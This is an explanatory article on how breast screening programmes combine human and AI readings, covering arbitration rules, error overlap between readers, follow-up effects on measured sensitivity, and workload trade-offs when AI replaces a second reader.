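# Dividing the work between people and AI in medical screening: effects on sensitivity, specificity and the risk from human error

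## How a screening programme turns several readings into one decision

Medical screening tests people without symptoms to find disease early, when treatment works better. Many screening tests produce an image that somebody has to judge. In breast screening the image is a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and in many European programmes two people judge each one before the programme decides whether to call the woman back. Software trained on past mammograms, usually called AI, can now do part of this work. A programme can use the same software at several points in the process, and the choice affects how many cancers it finds, how many healthy women it calls back, and how much of the remaining risk of a missed cancer comes from human error. Researchers have studied these arrangements most closely in breast screening. Other programmes are organised differently. In diabetic eye screening, for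 example, images pass up through tiers of graders.

### Few cases among many healthy people

A doctor examining a woman with a lump already has a reason to suspect cancer, whereas someone reading screening mammograms does not. *A short guide to cancer screening* (WHO Regional Office for Europe, 2022) compares roughly one person with symptoms examined for early diagnosis to thousands of people screened. Most of the people screened do not have cancer, so screening exposes many people to harm without benefiting them.

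The most common harm is an unnecessary recall. Recall is the decision to call a screened person back for further tests, which in breast screening can include a needle biopsy. England's official *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* links high recall rates to needless anxiety and an avoidable burden on the clinics that do the tests. Even a correct detection can do harm, because some women are treated for a slow-growing cancer that would never have caused them problems.

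Rarity also seems to change how people read. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a US hospital over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancers at about 1% of what the radiologists saw. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. False alarms rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be due to chance. The setting changed as well as the rarity, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Lack of effort in the clinic is an unlikely explanation, because the radiologists believed they were dealing with real patients there. Results from a test set with a high proportion of cancers may therefore be a poor guide to how the same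 people read in a live service.

### Five measures from one table

Suppose that 10,000 women attend screening. The programme recalls 400 of them and finds 90 cancers. Another 35 women have an interval cancer, which is a cancer diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. The number of cancers found is based on NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026), which reports 19,291 cancers among 2.15 million women screened in 2024/25, or 9.0 per 1,000. The recall rate is close to the 4.2% that *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) reports for ordinary human double reading at two London centres. The ratio of interval to screen-detected cancers is the same as in the London data.

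| | Cancer found at screening or before the next screen | No cancer in that time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 90 | 310 | 400 |
| Not recalled | 35 | 9,565 | 9,600 |
| Total | 125 | 9,875 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the programme recalls, here 90 of 125, or 72%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not recall, here 9,565 of 9,875, or 96.9%. The recall rate is 400 in 10,000, or 4%, and the cancer detection rate is 9 per 1,000. Positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who have cancer, here 90 of 400, or 22.5%. Sensitivity and specificity can describe the whole workflow or a single stage of it, such as one reader, and the figures for a single stage can differ greatly from those for the whole workflow.

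Nobody knows who the 35 women are until their cancers are diagnosed, so sensitivity takes years to measure. The recall rate, detection rate and positive predictive value can be calculated as soon as the recalled women have had their tests.

Far more of the women screened are free of cancer than have it, so a one-point change in sensitivity affects about one woman, while a one-point change in specificity affects 99, which is more than all the cancers the programme found. The same imbalance makes the positive predictive value low. In a clinic where half the patients had the disease, a test with this sensitivity and specificity would have a positive predictive value of about 96%. The two errors are not equally serious, however, because a missed cancer can be fatal.

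### From the first reader to the arbitrator

England invites women aged 50 up to 71 for breast screening every three years. An examination normally consists of four images, two of each breast. *Breast screening*, the official English guidance on image reading, last updated in 2024, requires double reading, in which two readers judge every examination. A reader here is any person or AI system that gives its own assessment of whether to recall the woman. In England today, readers are radiologists or other trained specialists, often radiographers, and each must report at least 5,000 cases a year.

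The first reader looks at the images and has access to any earlier mammograms the service holds and a note of any symptoms the woman mentioned. The reader then records whether she can return to routine screening or needs recall, and must give a reason for recall. The second reader does the same. The two readings are less independent than the phrase "double reading" suggests, because each centre can choose whether its software hides the first opinion from the second reader, and the paperwork may reveal that opinion even when the software hides it.

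If both readers see nothing suspicious, the woman gets a normal result and is invited again three years later. If they disagree, the examination is a discordant case and goes to arbitration, a later human decision by a third reader or a small panel. Women whom the arbitrators recall go to an assessment clinic.

*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* is a Dutch study of 99,013 screens. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. Second readers, who could not see the first reader's opinion, recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. This raised the detection rate from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screens, but only 13% of the extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 21% of the first readers' recalls.

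Arbitration is meant to improve the trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms. In *Screening mammography*, a study of 54,808 screens in the Capital Region of Denmark, sensitivity was 65.6% for the first reader, 61.6% for the second and 72.0% after consensus. Specificity was 97.1%, 97.6% and 97.6% respectively, so the consensus process found more cancers than either reader alone without more false alarms. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging describes a similar result from 805,206 women at 33 British centres, where double reading with arbitration found more cancers than single reading and recalled fewer women.

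The English guidance nevertheless holds that an arbitrator can raise specificity but not sensitivity. This is true when arbitration is compared with recalling every woman whom at least one reader flagged. The arbitrator sees only those women's examinations, so arbitration can only remove women from the recall group, including some with cancer. The whole workflow can still be more sensitive than one reader working alone, because the other reader can flag cancers that the first missed, and the arbitrator can then recall those women.

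### Two rules for what goes to arbitration

Some centres arbitrate only the cases on which the two readers disagree, and a woman whom both readers flag goes straight to assessment. Other centres arbitrate every proposed recall, even when the readers agree. English services may choose either rule, but the guidance strongly advises arbitrating every proposed recall if a service's recall rate is above the programme's standard.

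*Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?* (AuntMinnie) describes a Dublin centre with the narrower rule. Its readers disagreed on 1.3% of 187,333 screenings. A panel of three to five radiologists reviewed those cases and recalled 40% of the women, who accounted for 9.4% of all the cancers diagnosed.

Norway follows the broader rule. Each radiologist scores each breast from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 ("probably benign") or higher from either one sends the examination to a consensus discussion. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) followed 487,118 women through this system. Its counts imply that about 10% of examinations went to consensus and six in ten of those were dismissed, leaving a recall rate of 4.1%. Both radiologists had flagged 3,234 of the dismissed examinations. A centre that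 arbitrated only disagreements would have recalled those women without discussion.

In the Norwegian data, 23% of the screen-detected cancers had been flagged by only one of the two radiologists, so a consensus that dismissed every disagreement would have missed them. Of the 911 interval cancers, 117 arose in women whom the consensus had dismissed. Another 735 arose in women whose mammograms both radiologists had scored as normal, and no arbitration rule could have caught those.

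The study by Warren and colleagues included two London centres with different arbitration rules. The first arbitrated only disagreements and sent 3.9% of examinations to arbitration, while the second arbitrated every proposed recall and sent 11.3%. If a flag from either reader counts as a recall, specificity before arbitration was 93.6% at the first centre and 88.8% at the second. After arbitration it was 96.4% and 96.6%. Warren and colleagues attribute the gap before arbitration to the rules, because readers seem to flag more freely when they know that somebody will review every flag. If so, a reader's specificity depends partly on the arbitration that follows.

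The broader rule may lead arbitrators to dismiss more cancers. When new pairs of readers repeated the arbitration for the study, they dismissed about 5% of the cancers that the service had originally found at the centre with the narrower rule, and about 10% at the centre with the broader rule. Each centre had fewer than 200 such cancers, so the difference could be due to chance.

In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads the examination and decides, so there is no arbitration. Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee (2023), in *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, analysed 458,175 American examinations with tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that combines images taken from several angles. Radiologists recalled 8.3% of the women, with a specificity of 92.2%, and found 5.8 cancers per 1,000. Roughly 7% of recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared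 with 15% in Norway. The two countries differ in more than the number of readers, including the ages of the women and the imaging technique, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of double reading.

### Where AI can enter

An AI system of this kind typically gives each examination a score. The programme or the vendor has to choose the operating point, which is the score above which an examination counts as positive. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) sorts 13 studies into three ways of using the software. The prospective trials listed in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) include a fourth.

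- As an independent reader, AI casts one of the two votes in double reading.
- In triage, the AI score decides how many people, if any, read the examination.
- As a concurrent aid, AI shows marks or scores to a person who is reading, and has no vote.
- As an additional reader, AI runs after normal reading and sends suspicious examinations that nobody recalled back for human review.

A programme can combine these, for instance by using the score to decide whether a case gets one reader or two, then showing the readers the AI's marks.

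### How follow-up changes measured sensitivity

Onega and colleagues found a sensitivity of 87.4% for American radiologists reading alone, counting cancers diagnosed within 12 months of the screen. Martiniussen and colleagues counted cancers for 24 months, and found that Norwegian screening, which uses two readers and a consensus meeting, detected about 77% of them. These figures don't show that one American reader is more sensitive than the Norwegian process, because the Norwegian count includes cancers diagnosed in the second year and the American count doesn't.

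Schurz and colleagues measured how large this effect can be, using Swedish screening examinations and the original radiologists' decisions. They held specificity at 93% and changed only how soon after screening a cancer had to be diagnosed to count as one the screen should have caught. Sensitivity fell from 93% with 12 months of follow-up to 73% with 24, 54% with 36 and 33% with 48.

Warren and colleagues followed women for 39 months, long enough to include cancers found at the next screening round (next-round cancers). In their human arm, which kept the original readers' opinions and added the new arbitration, the workflow recalled 92.6% of the cancers that the service had found at the time, 5.9% of the interval cancers and 5.5% of the next-round cancers. Sensitivity across all three groups was 48.0%. In the table of 10,000 women, adding 60 next-round cancers, again in the London ratio,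 also lowers sensitivity, from 72% to 49%, although every woman's result is unchanged. Specificity hardly changes, because 60 women are a tiny fraction of the healthy group.

There is no single correct length of follow-up. The Danish study *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* used two years in its main analysis because that matches common practice in programmes that screen every two years. It also included later cancers in a second analysis, since a cancer can be present long before it is diagnosed. A short follow-up tends to favour the original readers in any comparison with AI. If the AI flags a cancer that those readers missed, and the cancer is diagnosed only after follow-up ends, the flag is counted as a false alarm. Schurz and colleagues concluded that 36 months was the shortest follow-up that avoided this bias in their data.

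A long window has the opposite fault, because it counts cancers that readers could not have seen as misses. Some interval and next-round cancers had not yet formed at the time of the screen or were not visible on the image. The Australian study *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* treats each interval or next-round cancer as a possible miss that needs careful review. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which radiologists who knew about the later diagnosis could see 20–25% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram. A sensitivity of 48% therefore does not mean that readers overlooked half of the visible cancers.

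Readers with a sensitivity of 93% in one study and readers with a sensitivity of 48% in another may be equally good. Sensitivities are safe to compare when they come from the same women, with the same follow-up and the same rule about which later cancers count.

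## The arithmetic of combined readings

If two readers each find 70% of cancers, a workflow that uses both can find anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on the rule that combines their opinions and how often they miss the same cancers.

### Three rules for two opinions

For each woman who has cancer, both readers recall her, only one does (a discordant case), or neither does. The sensitivity of the whole workflow depends on the sizes of these three groups.

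- If the programme recalls a woman whenever either reader says so, sensitivity = P(both recall) + P(disagree).
- If it recalls her only when both say so, sensitivity = P(both recall).
- If an arbitrator settles disagreements, sensitivity = P(both recall) + P(disagree) × P(arbitrator recalls, given disease and disagreement).

If the arbitrator recalled every discordant case, the third rule would become the first, which recalls a case when either reader does. If the arbitrator recalled none, it would become the second, which requires both readers to recall. The sensitivity and specificity of arbitrating discordant cases therefore always lie between those of the first two rules. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* covered 46 English centres, of which 13 used a third reader as arbitrator and 33 used a group. Where arbitrators review every proposed recall, P(both recall) must also be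 multiplied by the share of cancers flagged by both readers that the arbitrators recall.

For women without cancer, the same formulas give the false-positive rate (100% minus specificity). With arbitration of disagreements, this rate equals P(both recall) + P(disagree) × P(arbitrator recalls, given no disease and disagreement). A good arbitrator makes the last probability high for women with cancer and low for women without it, using the same images and without knowing who has cancer.

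Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) call the first two rules "OR" and "AND" and give their limits in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*. The OR rule is at least as sensitive as the more sensitive test, but no more specific than the less specific one. The same limits apply to the AND rule with sensitivity and specificity swapped. In the Dutch study *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, counting a recall by either reader raised false positives by 23% and cancers found by 13%.

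### Errors that two readers share

If two readers each miss 30% of cancers and their errors are unrelated, both of them miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. The real figure is usually higher, because some cancers are hard for anyone to see. The difference is the covariance of their misses:

P(both miss) = first reader's miss rate × second reader's miss rate + covariance

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied this equation to a person and a computer aid that search a mammogram separately. A positive covariance adds the same amount to P(both recall) as to P(both miss), and so lowers P(disagree) by twice that amount. For two readers with 70% sensitivity, the covariance can range from −0.09, where at least one of them sees every cancer, to 0.21, where they miss exactly the same cancers and the second reader finds no additional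 ones.

Covariance can arise without any contact between the readers. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2017) shows that when patients fall into two subgroups, the covariance depends on the product of the two tests' differences in sensitivity between the subgroups. Suppose 30% of cancers are hard to see, and each of two readers misses 79% of the hard ones and 9% of the rest. Each then misses 30% overall. Each reader's miss rate differs by 70 percentage points between the groups, so the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.10. An AI that misses 54% of the hard cancers and 20% of the others has almost the same overall sensitivity, but its covariance with either reader is only 0.05.

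The same reasoning applies to the arbitrator. A third reader with the same strengths and weaknesses as the first two would recall 70% of all cancers but only about 58% of those on which the first two disagreed, because a larger share of those are hard to detect. To do much better, an arbitrator needs something the first readers lacked, such as more time or a colleague to discuss the case with.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program each went through a million tests. Versions failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Separate development is therefore a weak reason to expect an AI and a radiologist to miss different cancers.

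Evidence from mammography is mixed on whether AI and radiologists miss the same cancers. According to Amoei and colleagues, Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) found in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* that lesions difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that either the AI or the human readers had missed. The median size was 9 mm for cancers the AI missed and 21 mm for those the human readers missed, which suggests that the two sometimes fail for different reasons. But the researchers chose these cases because the AI and the readers disagreed, so the sample cannot show how many cancers both would miss.

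### Measuring the overlap

Calculating a covariance requires both readers' decisions on people known to have the disease. epiR's *Sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests interpreted in series or parallel*, a manual page for a statistics package, gives an example with two tests for a salmon disease. One test detects 78.4% of infected fish and the other 92.6%, so if they were independent, both would be positive in 72.6%. Both were positive in 134 of 176 infected fish, or 76.1%, which gives a covariance of 0.035. Even this small covariance raises the share of infected fish that both tests miss to 5.1%, from the 1.6% expected under independence.

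Fanshawe and colleagues show how misleading it can be to assume that two tests make independent errors. In their study, a stool test for traces of blood detected nine of the ten bowel cancers among patients with symptoms. If a repeat test made independent errors, recalling anyone with at least one positive result would raise sensitivity from 90% to 99%. A correlation of 0.5 between the two results would reduce that to 94.5%. (Correlation is covariance rescaled so that its maximum is 1; for two readers with 70% sensitivity, a covariance of 0.10 is a correlation of about 0.48.) When the patients took a second test, it missed the same cancer as the first, so sensitivity stayed at 90%, though ten cancers are too few to establish the true figure. Among the 1,299 patients without cancer, many of the false alarms on the two tests came from the same people, so specificity was 86.4%, higher than the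 81.1% that independence would predict.

An audit of screen-detected cancers cannot show how many cancers both readers missed. *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013) found that readers had disagreed on 8.5% of 670 cancers. The corresponding figure in the Norwegian programme was 23%. The lower figure could mean that the British readers missed the same cancers, or that they missed very few.

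Overlap probably also varies within a service. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports agreement scores from 0.21 to 0.96 across 81 pairs of readers, but some pairs had read as few as 118 cases together, so part of that spread is chance. Overall agreement is also a poor substitute for the covariance on cancers. *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* (Stryhn, Lind and colleagues, 2000) relates covariance to kappa, a common measure of agreement that corrects for chance. But a kappa calculated over all screening examinations mostly reflects how readers assess healthy women, who make up about 99% of the total.

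A precise estimate also needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues, who write about doctors working with language models, imagine an audit of 1,000 cases in which the doctor is wrong on 9.5% and the model on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but in the imagined audit both are wrong in 1.5%, with a confidence interval from 0.9% to 2.5%. They suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected from independent errors. At these error rates, a doctor and model with independent errors would pass an audit of 1,000 cases only 3% of the time, and an audit of 20,000 cases 60% of the time. For breast screening, an audit of 1,000 cancers would need about 80,000 women, at the rates in the earlier table of 10,000.

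The covariance can also change if one reader sees the other's answer. In a trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, a language model repeated every diagnosis on the doctor's list in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first. The formulas here assume that each reader decides separately, so they do not apply when a person's errors depend on what the machine has just shown.

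### Replacing one reader with AI

If two human readers each find 70% of cancers and their results have a covariance of 0.10, both find 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.10, or 59%, of the cancers. Both miss 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.10, or 19%, and they disagree on the remaining 22%. If the arbitrator recalls 80% of the cancers they disagree on, the workflow's sensitivity is 59% + 0.8 × 22%, or 76.6%.

These invented figures are close to Norway's, where about 19% of cancers had looked normal to both radiologists and the programme found about 77%.

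The next case replaces one of the two people with an AI that also finds 70% of cancers, but whose detections have a covariance of 0.05 with the remaining reader's. The table also includes healthy women, on the assumption that each human reader recalls 4% of them, the AI recalls 8%, and any two readers both recall the same 1%.

| | Cancers: two people | Cancers: person and AI | Healthy women: two people | Healthy women: person and AI |
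|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both recall | 59% | 54% | 1% | 1% |
| Only one recalls | 22% | 32% | 6% | 10% |
| Neither recalls | 19% | 14% | 93% | 89% |

With the same arbitrator, sensitivity rises to 54% + 0.8 × 32%, or 79.6%. The AI is no better at finding cancer than the person it replaced, so the three-point gain comes entirely from the fact that the cancers it misses overlap less with those the remaining reader misses.

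But more of the cancers now depend on the arbitrator. If the arbitrator recalls only 60% of the cancers on which the two readings disagree, sensitivity falls to 73.2%, below the original 76.6%. The break-even point is about 71%, because 54% + 0.71 × 32% is roughly 76.6%. The loss comes from the stricter arbitration rather than the AI's reading, since two human readers with the same arbitrator would reach only 72.2%. Whether sensitivity holds up therefore depends on whether arbitrators treat a disagreement with AI as seriously as they treated a disagreement between colleagues.

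In general, a lower covariance increases the number of cancers recalled whenever the arbitrator recalls more than half of the discordant cancers. It moves equal numbers of cancers into the discordant group from the group that both readers found and the group that both missed. The workflow would otherwise have recalled all the cancers moved from the first group and none of those moved from the second, so an arbitrator who recalls exactly half of the moved cancers leaves the total unchanged.

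A less accurate AI can therefore sometimes be the better partner. Strigini and colleagues made this point about an algorithm that was especially good at finding the cancers readers find difficult, even if it was much worse on most others. Suppose an AI finds only 60% of cancers, but its errors are unrelated to those of a human reader with 70% sensitivity. Both miss 12% of cancers, and the workflow finds 78.8% if the arbitrator still recalls 80% of discordant cancers. That beats two people with 70% sensitivity each, but 46% of all cancers now go to arbitration, and the arbitrator would have to stay that reliable under a much larger load.

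*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared the original pairs of readers with a simulated pair of the first reader and an AI, using British data on 115,973 women, of whom 2,001 had cancer. Here too, the pair with AI detected more cancers, finding 231 that the two people had missed and missing 40 that they had found. A lower covariance would produce this result, but the AI was also more sensitive than the first reader (54.1% against 43.7%), so diversity cannot explain all of the gain.

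Warren and colleagues measured sensitivity before and after arbitration at two of the same services. Counting a recall by either reader, sensitivity was 55.7% for two people and 65.4% for a person and AI. After arbitration the figures were 48.0% and 49.2%, so most of the extra cancers flagged by the person and AI were not recalled.

### The larger pile of healthy women

In the example, the AI raises the share of healthy women who go to arbitration from 6% to 10%. The effect on the workflow's specificity depends on how many of these women the arbitrator recalls.

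| Share of discordant healthy women whom the arbitrator recalls | Specificity, two people | Specificity, person and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97.8% | 97.0% |
| 10% | 98.4% | 98.0% |

Both rates may be optimistic. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) audited 5,635 arbitrations at one English service and found that arbitrators recalled 27%, and that only 8.4% of the women they recalled had cancer. The AI's recall rate in the example is realistic for a system that still needs adjusting. When Kelly and colleagues ran their system silently alongside two live services, it first recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women. A new operating point lowered these rates to 6.7% and 10%, compared with 4.7% for the first human readers at both services.

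An arbitrator who faces more healthy women can protect specificity by becoming stricter, but will then miss more cancers. Suppose that the arbitrator recalled 80% of discordant cancers and 20% of discordant healthy women before the AI was introduced. Suppose also that 10,000 women are screened, with the earlier table's mix of 125 cancers and 9,875 healthy women. If the arbitrator keeps the same recall rates with the AI, the programme finds about four more cancers than before and recalls about 79 more healthy women. If the arbitrator lowers these rates to 60% and 10%, the programme finds about four fewer cancers than before the AI and recalls about 20 fewer healthy women.

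To match the original workflow on both measures, the arbitrator has to recall at least 71% of the discordant cancers and at most 12% of the discordant healthy women. This is demanding because the number of cases for arbitration has risen from about 620 to about 1,030 per 10,000 women, and only about 4% of those cases are cancers.

### A gate in front of the readers

In the strictest form of triage, women with low AI scores get a normal result without anyone looking at their images. A woman is recalled only if the AI passes her images to the readers and they decide to recall her. This AND rule can raise specificity but not sensitivity.

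Suppose the gate removes 4 of every 100 cancers. Sensitivity falls by four percentage points only if people would have found all four. If they would have missed three anyway, it falls by one point. For the two human readers and arbitrator in the example, who find 76.6% of cancers without a gate, sensitivity would fall to 72.6% in the first case and 75.6% in the second. If the gate's errors were unrelated to theirs, sensitivity would fall to about 73.5%.

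Shared errors therefore make an AI less useful as a second reader but less harmful as a gate. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for a broad class of statistical models. A higher correlation between the AI's and the radiologist's scores on diseased cases improves the combined performance when the AI rules cases out, and worsens it when a positive result from either is enough. For healthy cases the effects are reversed, since a gate is most useful when it removes the women whom the radiologist would have recalled by mistake.

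Mastrianni and colleagues tested the theory on 390 mammography images from Emory University in Atlanta, 119 of them with cancer. The correlation between the AI's scores and the radiologists' assessments was 0.40 for images with cancer and 0.09 for those without. On their own, the radiologists had a sensitivity of 76.3% and a specificity of 76.8%. The researchers then calculated what would happen if a gate removed 15% of the cancers and half of the healthy cases. Sensitivity fell by 6.6 points to 69.7%, whereas it would have fallen by more than 11 points if the errors had been independent. Specificity rose to 88.2%. In real screening, where cancer is rare, such a gate would roughly halve the number of images people have to read.

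The calculation assumes that radiologists would judge the remaining cases exactly as before. Mastrianni and colleagues themselves think this unlikely, because people change their threshold when disease becomes more or less common among the cases they read.

A gate's own miss rate can thus exaggerate the harm it does now. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging*, a review, describes a 2020 Swedish study that used the more relevant standard, whether radiologists would have detected the cancers that the AI removed from human reading. The study included 547 patients and 6,817 healthy women, and found that AI alone could clear many women without losing any cancer that the radiologists would have found.

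Even a gate that meets this standard limits what the programme can achieve later, because no later stage can recover a case that the gate has removed. If the gate removes 4% of cancers, the sensitivity of the workflow cannot exceed 96%, however good the readers and arbitrators are. In the example, the gate removes three cancers that today's readers would have missed, so removing them loses no detections at first. It becomes a loss if the readers improve or get better tools, because they could then have found those cancers.

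Sensitivity with arbitration has an upper limit for the same reason. Cancers that both readers pass as normal never reach the arbitrator, so even a perfect arbitrator could not raise sensitivity above 81% for the two human readers in the example above, or above 86% for the person and AI. Using AI as an additional reader can raise that limit.

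## AI in place of one of the two readers

Software that replaces a reader has to produce a decision for or against recall. The Google system that Kelly and colleagues tested on British mammograms draws boxes around suspicious areas, and the highest-scoring box sets the score for the whole examination. If that score is above the operating point, the AI's decision is to recall. Warren and colleagues, who used the same system, explain that it shows people the boxes but not the scores. An arbitrator therefore sees little difference between an examination that scores just above the operating point and one that scores far above it.

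The service then treats the AI's decision as it would a second reader's. If the AI and the human reader both judge a woman's images normal, she gets her result after only one person has looked at them. People still arbitrate any disagreement.

### Why half the readings is not half the work

Replacing one of two readers removes half of the first-stage readings. It also creates new disagreements, and settling one usually takes longer than reading an ordinary examination. If an arbitration takes as long as *c* single readings, then:

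- work with two people = 2 × women screened + *c* × arbitrations
- work with a person and AI = women screened + women whose images the AI cannot read + *c* × arbitrations

Kelly and colleagues, several of whom work for Google, estimated these quantities from the records of 25,000 women at each of five NHS services. Most of the women attended screening in 2015 or 2016, and the follow-up lasted 39 months. The researchers counted the cases that would have needed arbitration between the first reader and the AI in the simulated pairs.

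| | Two people | Person and AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage readings | 249,916 | 133,943 | −46.4% |
| Arbitrations | 7,740 | 12,408 | +60.3% |
| Total time, in single readings | 288,616 | 195,983 | −32.1% |

First-stage readings fell by less than half because the AI could not process every examination. Judging from the counts, about 9,000 women still had two human readers.

The total assumes that *c* is 5, based on older British timings that averaged 25 seconds for a single reading and 132 seconds for an arbitration. With the same counts, the saving would be 43% if an arbitration took as long as a reading, 21% if it took ten times as long, and zero if it took about 25 times as long.

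The number of human readings saved also depends on how many people arbitrate. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in Aberdeen whose main workflow used AI in place of some second readings and also as an additional reader. This workflow saved 31% of human readings if one person reviewed each case that the additional reader flagged, 25% if two people did, and 19% if three did. AI may also save time for some staff while adding work for others. In some services radiographers read mammograms but do not arbitrate, so AI would reduce the radiographers' work and increase the radiologists'.

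The effect of AI also depends on the rule for arbitration. Warren and colleagues found that AI increased arbitrations by 142%, from 891 to 2,158, at the London centre that arbitrates only disagreements. At the centre that arbitrates every proposed recall, arbitrations rose by 22%, from 2,558 to 3,125, partly because so many cases already went to arbitration there. Warren and colleagues put the savings in reading time at 36% and 44%, respectively. Those percentages match their counts only if the baseline excludes the time already spent on arbitration without AI. With that time included, the savings are 33% and 34%.

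Neither pair of figures includes the 8.7% of women whose examinations the software could not process. The Google system does not accept examinations of women with breast implants, examinations with more or fewer than the standard four images, or images that the service has to repeat. In Aberdeen, a different system left 10.4% of examinations unread. A service that replaces its second reader with AI therefore still needs people to do the second reading of these examinations, and a reliable way of sending the examinations to them. De Vries and colleagues also point out that any gain from AI looks smaller when averaged over everyone who attends, because women whose examinations the AI cannot read do not benefit.

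### Cancers flagged before arbitration

Of the 231 cancers that only the person and AI flagged, Kelly and colleagues classed 93% as higher-risk, meaning invasive or high-grade. They classed 88% of the 40 cancers that only the two people flagged as higher-risk. The detection rate rose from 8.7 to 10.2 per 1,000 women at services that arbitrate every recall, and from 8.5 to 10.2 at those that arbitrate only disagreements.

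But these detections were counted before arbitration, so a cancer counted if a reader had voted to recall the woman, whether or not an arbitrator would have acted on the vote. The figures do not show how many of the 231 women an arbitrator would have recalled, or how many of their cancers further tests could have confirmed at the time.

The AI can also be right to recommend recall but mark the wrong part of the image. It recommended recall for 25% of the women who later had an interval cancer. It marked the correct breast in 88% of those cases, but the cancer itself in only 58%. An arbitrator who finds nothing in the marked area has a good reason to dismiss the recommendation, even though the woman has cancer.

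The final number of healthy women recalled is equally uncertain. The AI flagged 6.5% of all women for recall, and the first reader flagged 5.5%. Among women attending for the first time, the AI flagged fewer than the first reader (7.1% against 11.8%), but the published figures imply that it flagged more among the rest (about 6.4% against 4.5%). Human readers can compare a new mammogram with earlier ones, but this AI does not. Many of its extra flags therefore concern women whose earlier images could show an arbitrator that a suspicious-looking area has not changed in years.

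### What happens when a simulation reuses old decisions

Old records contain no arbitration decision for a disagreement that arose only because AI replaced one of the readers. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) had to supply the missing decisions for many of their 275,900 examinations. The data came from seven sites in Britain and Hungary. The AI was Mia, made by Kheiron, which employed some of the researchers.

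When the AI and the first reader disagreed, Sharma and colleagues used the original arbitrator's decision if there was one, and the original second reader's opinion if there wasn't. At a centre that arbitrates only disagreements, no arbitration means the two original readers agreed, so the second reader's opinion is the same as the first reader's. The table shows what happens in the simulation for each combination of votes. When all three votes agree, the outcome doesn't change.

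| First reader | Original second reader | AI | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Recall | Not recalled, as before |
| Recall | Recall | Normal | Recalled, as before |
| Normal | Recall | Recall | Arbitrator's decision, as before |
| Recall | Normal | Normal | Arbitrator's decision, as before |
| Normal | Recall | Normal | Not recalled, whatever the arbitrator decided |
| Recall | Normal | Recall | Recalled, whatever the arbitrator decided |

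The AI can change the result only in the last two rows, where the original readers had disagreed and the AI agrees with the first. It can never change the result for a woman whom both readers had passed as normal, although most of its benefit would have to come from such cases. It can still miss a cancer that only the second reader had spotted. The method therefore biases the comparison towards no difference and, for cancer detection, somewhat against the AI.

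The effect on the results was large. Mia flagged 111 interval cancers, but only 27 counted as detected in the simulated workflow, close to the 26 that the first reader had flagged without help. At the British sites, sensitivity fell from 86.1% to 83.9%. If arbitrators had recalled the women with the other 84 cancers, sensitivity across the whole dataset would have been about three percentage points higher, enough to turn the loss into a gain. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge the problem and treat their detection figures as a lower bound.

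The British recall rate, which stayed at 3.8%, is just as hard to interpret. Mia's specificity there was about 90%, compared with 95–97% for the first readers, so it flagged thousands more healthy women than they did. The simulation dismissed nearly all of those flags automatically, whereas real arbitrators would have had to judge each one.

Arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3% of examinations, a much steeper rise than Kelly and colleagues later found with Google's system. The votes alone determine which examinations go to arbitration, so this rise does not depend on any simulated decision. Sharma and colleagues estimated that human work would fall by 44.8% if an arbitration took as long as one reading and by 30.0% if it took as long as four. If it took as long as five, as Kelly and colleagues assumed, the reduction would be about 25%.

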